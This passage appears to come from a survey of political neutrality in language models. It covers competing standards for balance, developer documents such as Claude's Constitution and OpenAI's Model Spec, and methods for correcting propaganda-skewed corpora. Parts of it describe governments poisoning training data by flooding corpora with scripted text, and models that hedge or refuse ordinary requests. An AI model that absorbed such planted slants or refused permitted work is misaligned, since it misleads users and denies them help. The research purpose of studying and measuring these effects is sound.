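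Requiring equal approval also puts a government's supporters on the same footing as the people it silences. Stray and colleagues discuss the general objection that formal equality between unequal groups preserves the status quo. They reply that equality already gives small groups more than their share, that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the stronger one away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. The last point hardly applies in a country where one side can imprison the other.

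The argument from trust is stronger. A correct answer does little good if the people who most need it have stopped reading. A Russian user who sees the official Russian view of Crimea stated fairly may well read on to the case against it. Stray and colleagues fear that people who feel excluded will retreat to sources that only their own side believes. A developer can address this by having the model present the best case for the user's side and then state the unwelcome facts, even if that lowers approval. A model that omits those facts to protect its ratings will lose the trust of anyone who knows them, even if it keeps the trust of people who have heard only the official account.

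## Which standard fits which kind of question

None of the four standards suits every political question. Experts have no special authority over what people should value, and approval from both sides can't settle a factual question, such as whether a dam has cracks. The most common way to reconcile the standards is to split a question into factual claims, predictions, value judgements and word choices, and apply a different standard to each.

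Suppose a user asks whether the United States should adopt a carbon tax of $50 per tonne. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the tax would add about 44 cents to the price of a gallon if sellers passed on all of it. The effect on price is a factual question, and a model should answer it from the evidence and from what qualified people conclude. How much the tax would cut emissions by 2040 is a prediction. The model should still rely on economists and energy modellers, but it should give a range instead of a single figure and put more trust in forecasters with good records.

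Whether it is fair that people who drive long distances would pay more is a value judgement, so the fitting standard is viewpoint parity or balanced approval. The model also has to choose a name for the policy. Supporters might prefer "pollution fee" and opponents "energy tax", but both would probably accept "carbon tax", so approval from both sides is a useful guide to wording. Corpus frequency is not the right standard for any part of the question, although counts can show which words and arguments are common.

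### The split in developers' written rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should be accurate on political subjects, use neutral terms where possible, and represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and generally not volunteer its political opinions.

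This passage combines three of the four standards. Accuracy and empirical consensus depend on evidence and experts, while making the best case for most viewpoints is a form of parity. The document also includes the hope that people across the political spectrum will rightly see Claude as fair, which is close to balanced approval. It doesn't mention how often a view appears in the corpus.

The rule about consensus works only if someone first separates the empirical parts of a question from the moral ones. A question about a carbon tax has both. Climate scientists agree that emissions warm the planet, but people disagree morally about who should pay to reduce them. If Claude gave several perspectives on the whole question, it would present the warming itself as open to dispute.

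The phrase "moral consensus" also exempts some value judgements from balanced treatment. Hardly anyone wants a model to weigh the arguments for and against slavery. But the rule doesn't specify whose consensus counts or how broad it has to be, and people in one country may agree on a moral question that divides people in another.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a principle called "Seek the truth together", which compares the model to a human assistant of high integrity. Its later post on political bias summarised the aim as keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, which users can override, for example to get a one-sided speech.

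OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Two of them, honesty and human agency, correspond roughly to the split. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed both would state the facts about a carbon tax and leave the choice to the user.

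Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for politics because separating fact from value is often hard in real questions, even though it is easy in textbook examples.

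Businesses that build products on these models can also change the defaults. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should generally go along with such changes within limits, so a debating app could have it argue only one side. A user who doesn't know about the instruction might mistake the result for a balanced answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbade models to apply instructions quietly in a way that would mislead the user, except when the instructions were marked as confidential.

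### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that full neutrality is impossible because a moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. But it accepts the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality comes in degrees, and it proposes eight techniques developers can use to get closer to it.

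| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users learn nothing, and refusing one side more often is a bias |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | Users may be confused, and the chosen fact can hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look strong |
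| One answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model answers consistently, whoever asks and whichever side the question concerns | Answers can't suit individual needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own bias | Users see fewer opposing views |
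| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People choose among systems with different biases | Contradictory answers may overwhelm people |

Some of these techniques are much less useful when the systems have learned from one-sided text. Fisher and colleagues define neutrality through diversity as Var(*M*₁(*x*), …, *Mₙ*(*x*)) > *k*, which means that the variance among *n* systems' answers to the same question *x* must exceed a threshold *k*. The nine models Messing tested came from five competing companies, yet all described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Users can't avoid a slant by switching to another company's chatbot if it has the same slant.

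Reflective neutrality is even less help. Its one rule for everybody is to agree with the user, so people who have read only state newspapers would get the state's view back. Uniform neutrality is more promising. Its formal condition is *M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*), where *K* and *L* are two sets of information about the user or the setting. If *K* is "writes in Chinese" and *L* is "writes in English", the comparisons by Waight and colleagues test this condition, and the models failed. But a model could pass by giving the same slanted answer in both languages.

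Fisher and colleagues describe two ways to choose a technique for a particular answer. One is a static process, which uses fixed principles, such as a decision tree. In their example tree, "Where can I vote?" gets a plain answer, a seriously harmful request gets a refusal, and a question of political opinion gets reasonable pluralism. If the prompt includes a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint, the model may give a slanted answer as long as it labels it as such. When a balanced overview isn't feasible, partial information or avoidance is preferred to outright refusal.

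Anyone can inspect such a decision tree and get the same result each time, but it is rigid and can reflect its designer's biases. Fisher and colleagues give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a hard case. Someone who asks whether the question has a factual answer will send it down one branch, while someone who asks whether the public is politically divided over it may send it down another.

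A dynamic process uses people's preferences to decide how the model should respond, for example by training it on users' choices between responses. It adapts better to unusual questions, but the majority can impose its preferences. This is a serious weakness where a government has spent decades shaping what the majority believes.

The researchers also tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see which technique each used. For one set of questions, they turned the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 requests for the model's opinion. They thought a model should answer these directly, and GPT-4o did so in 64.6 percent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent and avoided the question in 16.7 percent.

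Whether Claude was too cautious depends on how you classify the questions. Statements about rights are value judgements, which would normally call for balance, but Fisher and colleagues treated these as settled. Eight countries abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and governments still disagree about what several of its articles require. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of the desired technique is subjective. The labels are also rough, because GPT-4o assigned them, including those for its own answers. People checked only 15 answers per set of questions, with 75 percent agreement.

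### Four questions under four standards

The differences between the four standards are easiest to see when they are applied to the same questions. Each cell below describes the answer a standard would probably produce.

| Question | Corpus frequency | Expert consensus | Viewpoint parity | Balanced approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is China an autocracy? | Depends on the language, with more weight for the official denial in Chinese | Yes, by the usual criteria of political science | Equally good cases for yes and no | A description of how China chooses its leaders, with each side's name for the system |
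| What is Taiwan's status? | Beijing's position has more weight in mainland text than in English | Self-governing in practice, with a disputed legal status | Equal treatment of each position, including the status quo | The facts of who governs, with each claim attributed |
| Did a Russian strike kill the Danish F-16 instructor Jepp Hansen? | Yes, until denials outnumber the reports | No | Half the space for an invented death | No, if both sides trust the denial |
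| Should a country adopt a carbon tax? | Whatever the side that writes more prefers | A cheap way to cut emissions, but no verdict on whether to adopt it | Equally good cases for and against | The best arguments on both sides, with no verdict |

No row has the same answer in every column. Parity and balanced approval give nearly the same answer on the carbon tax, and expert consensus and balanced approval could give similar answers on Taiwan. Under corpus frequency, the answer always depends on who has written the most.

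**China.** Political scientists usually classify a government by how people gain and lose power. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which collects ratings of political systems from country specialists, calls China a closed autocracy, meaning that citizens can't choose the head of government or the legislature in multiparty elections. In March 2023 the National People's Congress gave Xi Jinping a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none. The Chinese government rejects the label and calls its system "whole-process people's democracy".

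Equal essays for and against calling China an autocracy would suit a user preparing for a debate, but not one who simply wants to know whether it is one. An answer to the second user should probably explain how China chooses its leaders, say that this makes it an autocracy by the usual criteria, and include what the government calls the system instead. This gives expert opinion most of the weight while including the official view.

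The question of Taiwan's status is partly factual and partly legal. Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, and the People's Republic of China has never governed it. About a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan under its official name, the Republic of China. A model should state these facts plainly in every language. Whether Taiwan is legally a state is harder to answer. Some lawyers argue that it meets the usual tests of statehood because it has a population, a territory, a government and the ability to deal with other states. Others reply that it has never formally claimed to be a state separate from China. Experts have no consensus on this, so a model that followed the standard properly would describe the disagreement.

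What should happen to Taiwan is a value judgement, so a model should give each main position a fair hearing. The model must also choose a noun for Taiwan, and "country", "province" and "region" each imply a position on its status. Even the international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, so a programmer who copies the list into a drop-down menu adopts Beijing's wording without thinking about it.

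The war claim is the clearest case for expert consensus, if "experts" includes people with access to the Danish military's records. A real Danish officer would have left traces before the strike, such as colleagues, relatives or a school, and nobody has produced any. Those traces would exist even if Denmark had a motive to hide the death. Approval from both sides is an unreliable standard for this claim, since supporters of the war may prefer the version in which the strike hit its target.

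More than 3,500 American economists signed a 2019 statement calling a carbon tax the "most cost-effective lever" for cutting emissions at the necessary scale and speed. Economists can study whether a tax costs less than regulation, so their agreement on that deserves weight. How fast emissions need to fall depends partly on how much people today should give up for people who aren't born yet, which is a value judgement.

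### Words that describe and judge at once

The China question doesn't divide neatly into fact and value, because "autocracy" describes how a government works and, for most readers, also condemns it. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts. "Terrorist" is another, since it describes something a person did and also condemns the act. If ordinary political language is full of thick concepts, a developer can't assign every sentence to one standard.

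The usual reply is to replace a contested label with the facts that would justify it. A model can say that China holds no multiparty national elections, or that a group planted a bomb in a market, without labelling the government or the group. It can also say who uses the label. The United States and the European Union, for example, list Hamas as a terrorist organisation, and many other countries don't. Similarly, the BBC generally uses "terrorist" only when it quotes or attributes the term.

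Stating a definition also works. "China is an autocracy if that means a state without competitive national elections" is a factual claim that a Chinese official could accept. The argument is then about whether the definition is right, and readers can at least see that. Some definitions are still better than others. One that counted every state with "democratic" in its name as a democracy would include North Korea and be useless for comparing governments.

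Evenhandedness requires the model to apply its definition to every country. Saudi Arabia's citizens don't elect their king or a national legislature. A model that called China an autocracy and Saudi Arabia only "a monarchy" would be correct about both, but it would use the unflattering word for a rival of the United States and not for an American partner. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question about many countries and checking whether the answers follow the stated criteria.

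Careful wording has limits, though. "Killed 40 people" and "caused 40 casualties" differ in tone even when both are true, and a model can't always choose its words by what both sides approve of. The Russian government called its 2022 invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and its supporters may dislike any answer that says "invasion". A compromise such as "the events in Ukraine" might offend fewer people, but it would omit that Russian troops crossed the border. The model should establish the facts before it looks for words that both sides can accept.

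### True statements in a slanted answer

Splitting an answer into claims can also miss their combined effect. Suppose a model answers the carbon-tax question with five accurate statements about higher prices and lost jobs, and none about floods or droughts. Every statement would pass a fact-check, yet the answer argues against the tax. Graham and colleagues' experiment with economics answers suggests that models can also learn a political slant from this kind of selection.

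One remedy is to apply the standards in order. A developer would first discard every answer that contains a false statement or omits an essential fact, then use approval from both sides to choose among the rest. This would solve the problem of the cracked dam, because the answer that leaves out the cracks would be discarded before anyone rated it.

Somebody still has to decide which facts are essential. A reasonable test is whether learning a fact would change the minds of many people on either side. The cracks in the first dam would probably pass, but the name of the engineer who found them wouldn't. The test can give wrong answers, but people who disagree about the dam could still agree on most of its results, and researchers could check this by showing them the facts one at a time.

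### When a flood decides what counts as settled

The most serious problem with the split comes from the training corpus. A model required to present several perspectives where consensus is lacking must first determine whether consensus exists, and it has learned to do that largely from the same corpus. A government that dominates the corpus can therefore influence which standard the model applies, as well as the answers it gives under that standard.

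An invented example shows how few documents this could take. Suppose 1,000 documents reject a false claim and none support it. If space is allotted by corpus frequency, a government would have to publish 1,000 documents supporting the claim to get half the space. Now suppose the developer's rule is to treat a claim as disputed, and give both sides equal space, if at least 10 percent of the documents on the subject support it. The government then needs only 112 documents, because 112 out of 1,112 is just over 10 percent.

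The same rule can hide a real dispute. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, adding 301 favourable documents brings the opposing share below 10 percent, and the model would then present the policy as uncontroversial. Developers are unlikely to use such a crude count, but any model that infers controversy from how much people seem to argue has a similar weakness.

People exploited this weakness in journalism long before language models existed. In 1969, when medical evidence already linked smoking to cancer, a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The companies only needed to persuade the public that scientists still disagreed, not that cigarettes were safe.

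The opposite mistake is to treat an open question as settled. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made, and it stopped in May as scientists and officials reopened the question of the virus's origin. Many virologists still think the virus came from animals, while some American intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. Nobody can settle the question, partly because China has restricted data. A model that had learned in 2020 to treat it as closed would have been wrong about the state of the evidence, whichever explanation turns out to be true.

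One reply from defenders of the split is to apply the tests of independence and freedom to dissent earlier, when the model decides which standard to follow. If the 112 documents all repeat one ministry's statement, they would then count as one source, which is not enough to treat a claim as disputed.

Another reply is to have people, instead of the model, sort questions on the subjects that propagandists target most. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they make an exception where the lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Flooding looks like such a case. A hand-maintained list of settled questions is hard to flood, but somebody has to revise it as evidence changes, which Facebook was slow to do.

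It also helps if a model describes the evidence and says how strong it is, instead of only labeling a question "settled" or "disputed". If the model then misjudges which kind of question it is answering, the answer will have the wrong emphasis, but it won't present a refuted claim as one side of a debate. For the origin of COVID-19, the model would describe the evidence for each explanation and the missing data, without having to declare the question open or closed.

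Whoever sorts the questions has political influence, even if every later step is fair. Classifying "Are transgender women women?" as a question about biology, values or choice of words largely determines the answer. Critics already examine the people who make such decisions. Sibarium (2026), for example, wrote *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon about the ethicists who help shape Claude's values. A developer can reduce this influence by having people from opposing sides sort the same questions separately. If they agree, the classification is probably safe to use. If they disagree, the model can explain that people dispute what kind of question it is, and answer it under each reading.

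## Technical ways to correct a skewed model

Once a developer has chosen a standard for a question, they can try to meet it by changing the corpus before pretraining, rewarding different answers in post-training, or changing the instructions and sources the model receives when people use it. Later changes are cheaper and easier to reverse, but they alter less of what the model has learned.

An invented example shows what changes to the corpus can achieve. Suppose 100 documents discuss a government institution, and 24 of them repeat one official script that calls it democratic. Of the other 76, 19 also call it democratic and 57 don't. (The 24 percent is realistic. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated wording in that share of Chinese documents on party plenums, although those documents copy many different scripts.)

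| Change to the corpus | Documents left | Share with the script | Share calling the institution democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 24% | 43% |
| Remove pages on known state sites | 97 | 22% | 41% |
| Add 24 articles that dispute the claim | 124 | 19% | 35% |
| Keep at most five copies of any text | 81 | 6% | 30% |
| Keep one copy of any text | 77 | 1.3% | 26% |
| Remove the script entirely | 76 | 0% | 25% |

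The second row assumes that three of the 24 copies are on known state sites, which is close to the 12 percent of matching documents that Waight and colleagues traced to government or news sites. Keeping one copy has almost the same effect as removing the script entirely, and the model can still learn what the government says about itself.

### Removing copies and limiting their weight

Collapsing 24 copies into one is difficult in practice. CulturaX, the corpus where the researchers found the scripted text, had already been deduplicated.

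Most deduplication programs turn each page into a set of short word sequences and measure how much two sets overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, *J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the number of sequences both pages contain divided by the number that either contains. Checking every pair of Chinese documents in CulturaX would take about 18 quadrillion comparisons, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A random function gives every sequence a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals *J*, so the share of matches across many functions is a good estimate of *J*. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a corpus whose makers used 240 functions and treated pages as duplicates at a similarity of 0.8.

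That threshold catches whole copies but misses partial ones. Suppose two pages contain 1,000 sequences each, and half of each page comes from the same script. They share 500 sequences out of a combined 1,500, so their similarity is only 0.33 and both stay in the corpus. They would need to share 889 to reach 0.8. Waight and colleagues would count two pages of this length as a match if they shared 200. A reposted script surrounded by adverts, comments and links can therefore survive deduplication and expose the model to the full official wording.

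The dataset's paper, *CulturaX* (2023), shows two more gaps. Its makers deduplicated each language separately, so translations of the same script count as different texts. To avoid shrinking small languages further, they did not deduplicate those with fewer than 100,000 documents, nearly half of all the languages. This was sensible, but state outlets can supply an especially large share of the text in those languages.

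Copies also build up over time, because crawlers visit the same page repeatedly. The makers of FineWeb deduplicated each crawl separately, and Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media pages in what remained. Deduplicating across all the crawls would cut that to 58 million, but it would also remove repeated pages from other publishers, so state media's share of the corpus might fall by much less than half.

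A lower threshold would catch more partial copies, but also pages that quote a law, print a news agency's report or reproduce a speech at length to attack it. Comparing paragraphs is more precise. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde built a model for 34 European languages. Tilde's program marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs are. This should catch many reposts that a page-level comparison misses, though not faithful paraphrases.

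When several articles paraphrase the same source, a developer can limit their combined weight instead of deleting any of them. The formula for the effective number of sources is one way to set the limit. If 24 articles rework the same ministry briefing and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, together they should get the weight of about two independent articles. Recognising the common origin and estimating the correlation are difficult, since the articles may not mention the briefing.

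There is little direct evidence that any of these methods changes a model's politics. Ordinary data cleaning seems to have little effect. Ceron and colleagues compared four pretraining datasets curated to different degrees and found that the datasets' positions on eight policy issues had an average correlation of 0.96. On some issues, curation changed how strongly the text leaned, but not in which direction.

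### Filtering by site or by content

Blocking known propaganda sites takes little effort, and anyone can inspect the list. *SWARM* (2026) tested a blocklist on search results in several languages, which human annotators had checked for support of Russian propaganda narratives. The blocklist found 35 percent of the supporting documents, and only 43 percent of the documents it flagged supported a narrative.

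The list missed 251 supporting documents, and 69 percent of them were on the sites of mainstream news organisations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. A newspaper may publish one commentary that repeats a Russian narrative without being a propaganda outlet, so adding the newspaper to the list would remove a great deal of ordinary reporting. Outsiders can also put text on reputable sites through public comment sections, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a way into training data.

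The alternative is to have a language model judge each document. In *SWARM*'s tests, models did this about equally well in the original language and in English translation. However, they tended to mistake discussion of a narrative, such as the claim that Western media censor important information, for support of it. A filter with this fault would delete articles that examine propaganda along with the propaganda.

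At Tilde, Bergmanis and colleagues filtered text by source and then by topic. They first blocked sites on lists of banned propaganda outlets, such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text, so they sorted the text into 200 topic groups and removed the groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

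The filter selects text by topic, regardless of viewpoint. A report on the war by exiled Russian journalists has many of the same keywords as a state broadcaster's report, so the filter probably deleted some of the best evidence against the propaganda. The model may then rely more on what it learned about the war in other languages, which could be an improvement. But the paper's benchmarks measure grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they don't show how the filter affected the model's political answers.

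### Labelling sources

A developer can also keep state media in the corpus and label where each document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labeled each page by putting its web address in front of its text, then left the addresses out for the last 10 percent of training so that the model would also work without them.

In the example of the 100 documents, a model trained without labels learns that 43 percent call the institution democratic. With accurate labels, it could learn that all the scripted pages call it democratic, compared with 25 percent of the other documents. The developer could then prompt the model to answer as the other sources do, and the model would still be able to describe the official line.

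Source labels affect what a model writes. Putting "wikipedia.org" in front of a prompt made toxic text several times less likely, and an invented address, "factquizmaster.com", raised accuracy on commonsense questions by 6 percentage points. After testing meaningless codes in place of the addresses, the researchers concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A developer could therefore label political outlets with neutral codes, without having to call any of them propaganda.

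Labels that identify documents may be more useful than labels that rate them. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with pages' web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to perform as well as a model trained without them did after 100 billion. Labels for a page's quality or topic did not noticeably change how fast the model learned.

These benefits concern learning speed, general knowledge and toxicity, so they are only indirect evidence about politics. Web addresses would also mislabel most of the scripted text, since a script reposted on a travel site would carry the travel site's address. A developer would instead have to match the text against known scripts and label the matches. If a user's question has no label, the model may well draw on the usual mixture of sources, so somebody still has to choose which label to add.

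### Adding missing text

To replace text that censors deleted, a developer can search web archives, license material from exiled newspapers, or translate reporting from other languages.

Repeating text already in the corpus is easier. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated the text of smaller languages up to 2.5 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 to 22.9 billion tokens. This trains the model more on a language but doesn't change the balance within it. The state outlets' 17.8 percent share of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues examined would stay the same if every page appeared 2.5 times. Repeating only the other pages would reduce it to 8 percent. The model would train on the same independent articles more often, but the repetition wouldn't add any facts or arguments missing from those articles.

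Translations can supply new facts and arguments, but they also bring in the original writers' interests and the translator's mistakes. Coverage of Uyghur politics translated from American newspapers was written mostly for American readers, so a developer should also look for text by Uyghurs abroad.

### Rewarding written character traits

Post-training is the most practical stage for many corrections because it needs little text, but it can also add skew. In the one model family whose training Ceron and colleagues could follow from start to finish, the example conversations used in post-training took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of eight policy issues. Checking these conversations is an obvious first step, and much easier than checking trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

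In a method it calls character training, Anthropic writes down traits it wants the model to have, then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers by how closely they match those traits and makes higher-scoring answers more likely. One trait is to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views.

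An advantage of written traits is that outsiders can read and criticise them. But the first trait here describes American politics, and a model could satisfy it while repeating the Chinese government's account of China. Traits can also conflict. One of Anthropic's traits rules out rhetoric that could be used for political ads, while the company's current aims include making the best case for most viewpoints on request. A model rewarded for both might hesitate to write an ordinary persuasive essay.

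Anthropic calls the process experimental and doesn't compare models trained with and without the traits. Claude's high scores on the company's even-handedness test are therefore weak evidence that this method works, since the rest of Claude's training could also have produced them.

### Training on balanced pairs

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after training. They trained it with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

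For half of the prompts, the judge rewarded helpful answers and penalised refusals and heavy hedging. For the other half, Gemini wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer on each topic. The judge then placed Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (closer to the left-leaning reference) to 5 (closer to the right-leaning one), with the highest reward at 3. The balance reward was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced answer with no content received very little reward.

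The model had to be rewarded for both balance and helpfulness. It learned to hedge everything when rewarded only for balance, and to adopt whatever slant the prompt suggested when rewarded only for helpfulness.

The researchers tested the result on 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. They asked the model to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, with five wordings of each request, for a total of 1,000 pairs of requests. A different judge, GPT-5.5, scored whether the two answers in a pair had similar framing ("sentiment consistency") and how fully the model helped with each request ("helpfulness consistency").

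| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without a system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The trained Qwen beat every commercial model in the comparison, but unlike them, it had been trained for a very similar test. Its result on Anthropic's paired prompts, which are worded quite differently, is more persuasive. On those prompts, its score rose from 82 to 98 percent and its refusals fell from 4 percent to none.

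Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers define what counts as balanced. If Gemini writes a fierce left-leaning answer and a mild right-leaning one, the midpoint leans left, and training will move the model toward it. A model trained on a corpus flooded with one-sided text is especially likely to write such unequal references. The researchers suggest having people from each side write the references in future work.

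The rewards also measure framing and helpfulness without checking an answer's claims against evidence. For instance, the test pairs the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes and treats a difference in framing as a fault, even if the facts about the two men justify it.

Another experiment tries to separate slant from content by labelling the slant. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses 3,240 new pairs of prompts, with answers written from one of four positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers train Llama-3.1-8B on the answers together with labels that name their slant. When they use the trained model, they give it the label "UNBIASED", which describes none of the four positions, and they expect more even-handed answers. They compare this model with one trained without labels and another trained with shuffled labels.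 The model trained with shuffled labels is a useful control because any improvement it shows can't come from learning what the labels mean.

### Steering internal activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it is answering, without further training. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model's components produce as they process text. If these differ consistently between liberal and conservative text, a program can shift them in either direction.

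Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts and looked for the attention heads (components that combine information from different words) whose activations best distinguished the two. The best head did so with 90 percent accuracy. For each of the top 256 heads, a quarter of the total, they calculated a direction

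*v* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖,

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average activations for the two kinds of text. While the model answered questions, they added *ασv* to each head's output. Here *σ* adjusts for how widely that head's activations normally vary, and *α* sets the strength of the push.

Researchers measured the effect of steering with the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Steering moved the English answers in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the instructions. Steering directions calculated from English text also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model seems to represent political positions partly in a form shared across languages.

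The main side effect was that the model often gave unusable answers. The table shows the average number of unusable answers out of 62 at a strength of *α* = 25.

| Language | Before steering | Steered toward conservative | Steered toward liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

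Steering Turkish answers toward liberal positions made more than half of them unusable, so the measured shift depends on the minority that remained. The damage also varied with language and direction in ways that could not be predicted from the English results. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes a possible improvement that combines directions from several layers of a model and gives more weight to those that preserve the quality of its answers.

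Steering is an imprecise way to correct a model trained on text flooded with a government's praise of itself. A direction from conservative to liberal has little to do with whether the model repeats that praise, so a developer would need to calculate a new direction from favourable and critical texts about that government. Pushing every answer by the same amount would also fail where the model's lean changes with the topic, which Amayuelas and colleagues found in every language they tested.

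### System prompts

A system prompt is the easiest correction to make, because a developer can write one in an afternoon, apply it to every conversation and withdraw it the next day. Anthropic says its prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers but is "not a foolproof method".

Phan and colleagues tested that prompt on Claude Opus 4.7 (see the table above). Sentiment consistency rose by 11.5 percentage points and helpfulness consistency fell by 11.9, so the average hardly changed. Many answers went from fully to partly helpful.

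This doesn't contradict Anthropic, since both scores changed a great deal. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what users want. An argument against capitalism that is full of caveats is less helpful to the person who asked for it, but it is also less likely to mislead a reader who sees nothing else. Newer Claude models have scored 98 percent or more on Anthropic's own test, at least one of them without a system prompt, which suggests that training can achieve much of what the company once needed a prompt for.

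### Varied sources and named sources

Retrieval can correct a skew as well as cause one. If articles from one country's state media bias answers toward its territorial claims, a developer can restore balance by retrieving articles from every claimant and from sources outside the dispute.

Equal numbers of articles don't guarantee equal influence, however. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues review found that multilingual retrieval systems favour evidence in the language of the question or in widely used languages. A system asked about Crimea in Russian could therefore base its answer mainly on Russian articles even if it had also found Ukrainian ones.

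The model must also judge the sources it receives. *The SMeL Test* (2025) sets out tasks that measure this. In one, the only relevant document comes from an untrustworthy source, and the model should decline to answer instead of copying it. In another, a good source and a bad one contradict each other. Every document includes a web address, which gives the model some basis for judging which sources to trust.

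It is unclear how models come to trust one outlet more than another. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often news outlets' names appear in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards", using public corpora that probably overlap with the models' training data. The counts didn't match the models' preferences among the outlets. The training text could still influence those preferences, because the counts also include documents that accuse an outlet of violating journalistic standards.

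A single reliability rating for each outlet would be too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that a source's credibility depends on the claim. Xinhua, China's state news agency, is an excellent source for what a ministry announced but a poor one for whether its policy worked. The paper also cites a distinction between misjudging a source and failing to use a correct judgement of it, and better ratings would help only with the first.

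Naming the source lets users make this judgement themselves. A chatbot can easily name the source of a page it has just retrieved. For claims learned in pretraining, the model usually has no record of the source and may invent one if a user asks. Source labels in the corpus might help if they identify the original script and not just the site that reposted it.

### One answer in every language

The simplest way to stop a model from answering differently in different languages is to translate every question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. A person who asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy would then get the same answer as someone who asked in English, and the gap that Waight and colleagues measured would disappear.

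They warn that forced translation would remove only "a visible symptom". The scripted text would still have influenced the model's weights, and in the Llama experiment it also had some effect on answers in English. Forced translation would make that influence harder to detect, because researchers could no longer compare the model's answers across languages.

Routing every question through English would also give all users the skews of English text. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) measured political stance in many languages with 62 statements, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The average was −1.10 in English (95 percent interval −2.07 to −0.04) and −0.03 in Spanish (−0.97 to 0.86). The intervals overlap, so the difference is uncertain, but a Spanish speaker might well get a more slanted answer through English than directly in Spanish.

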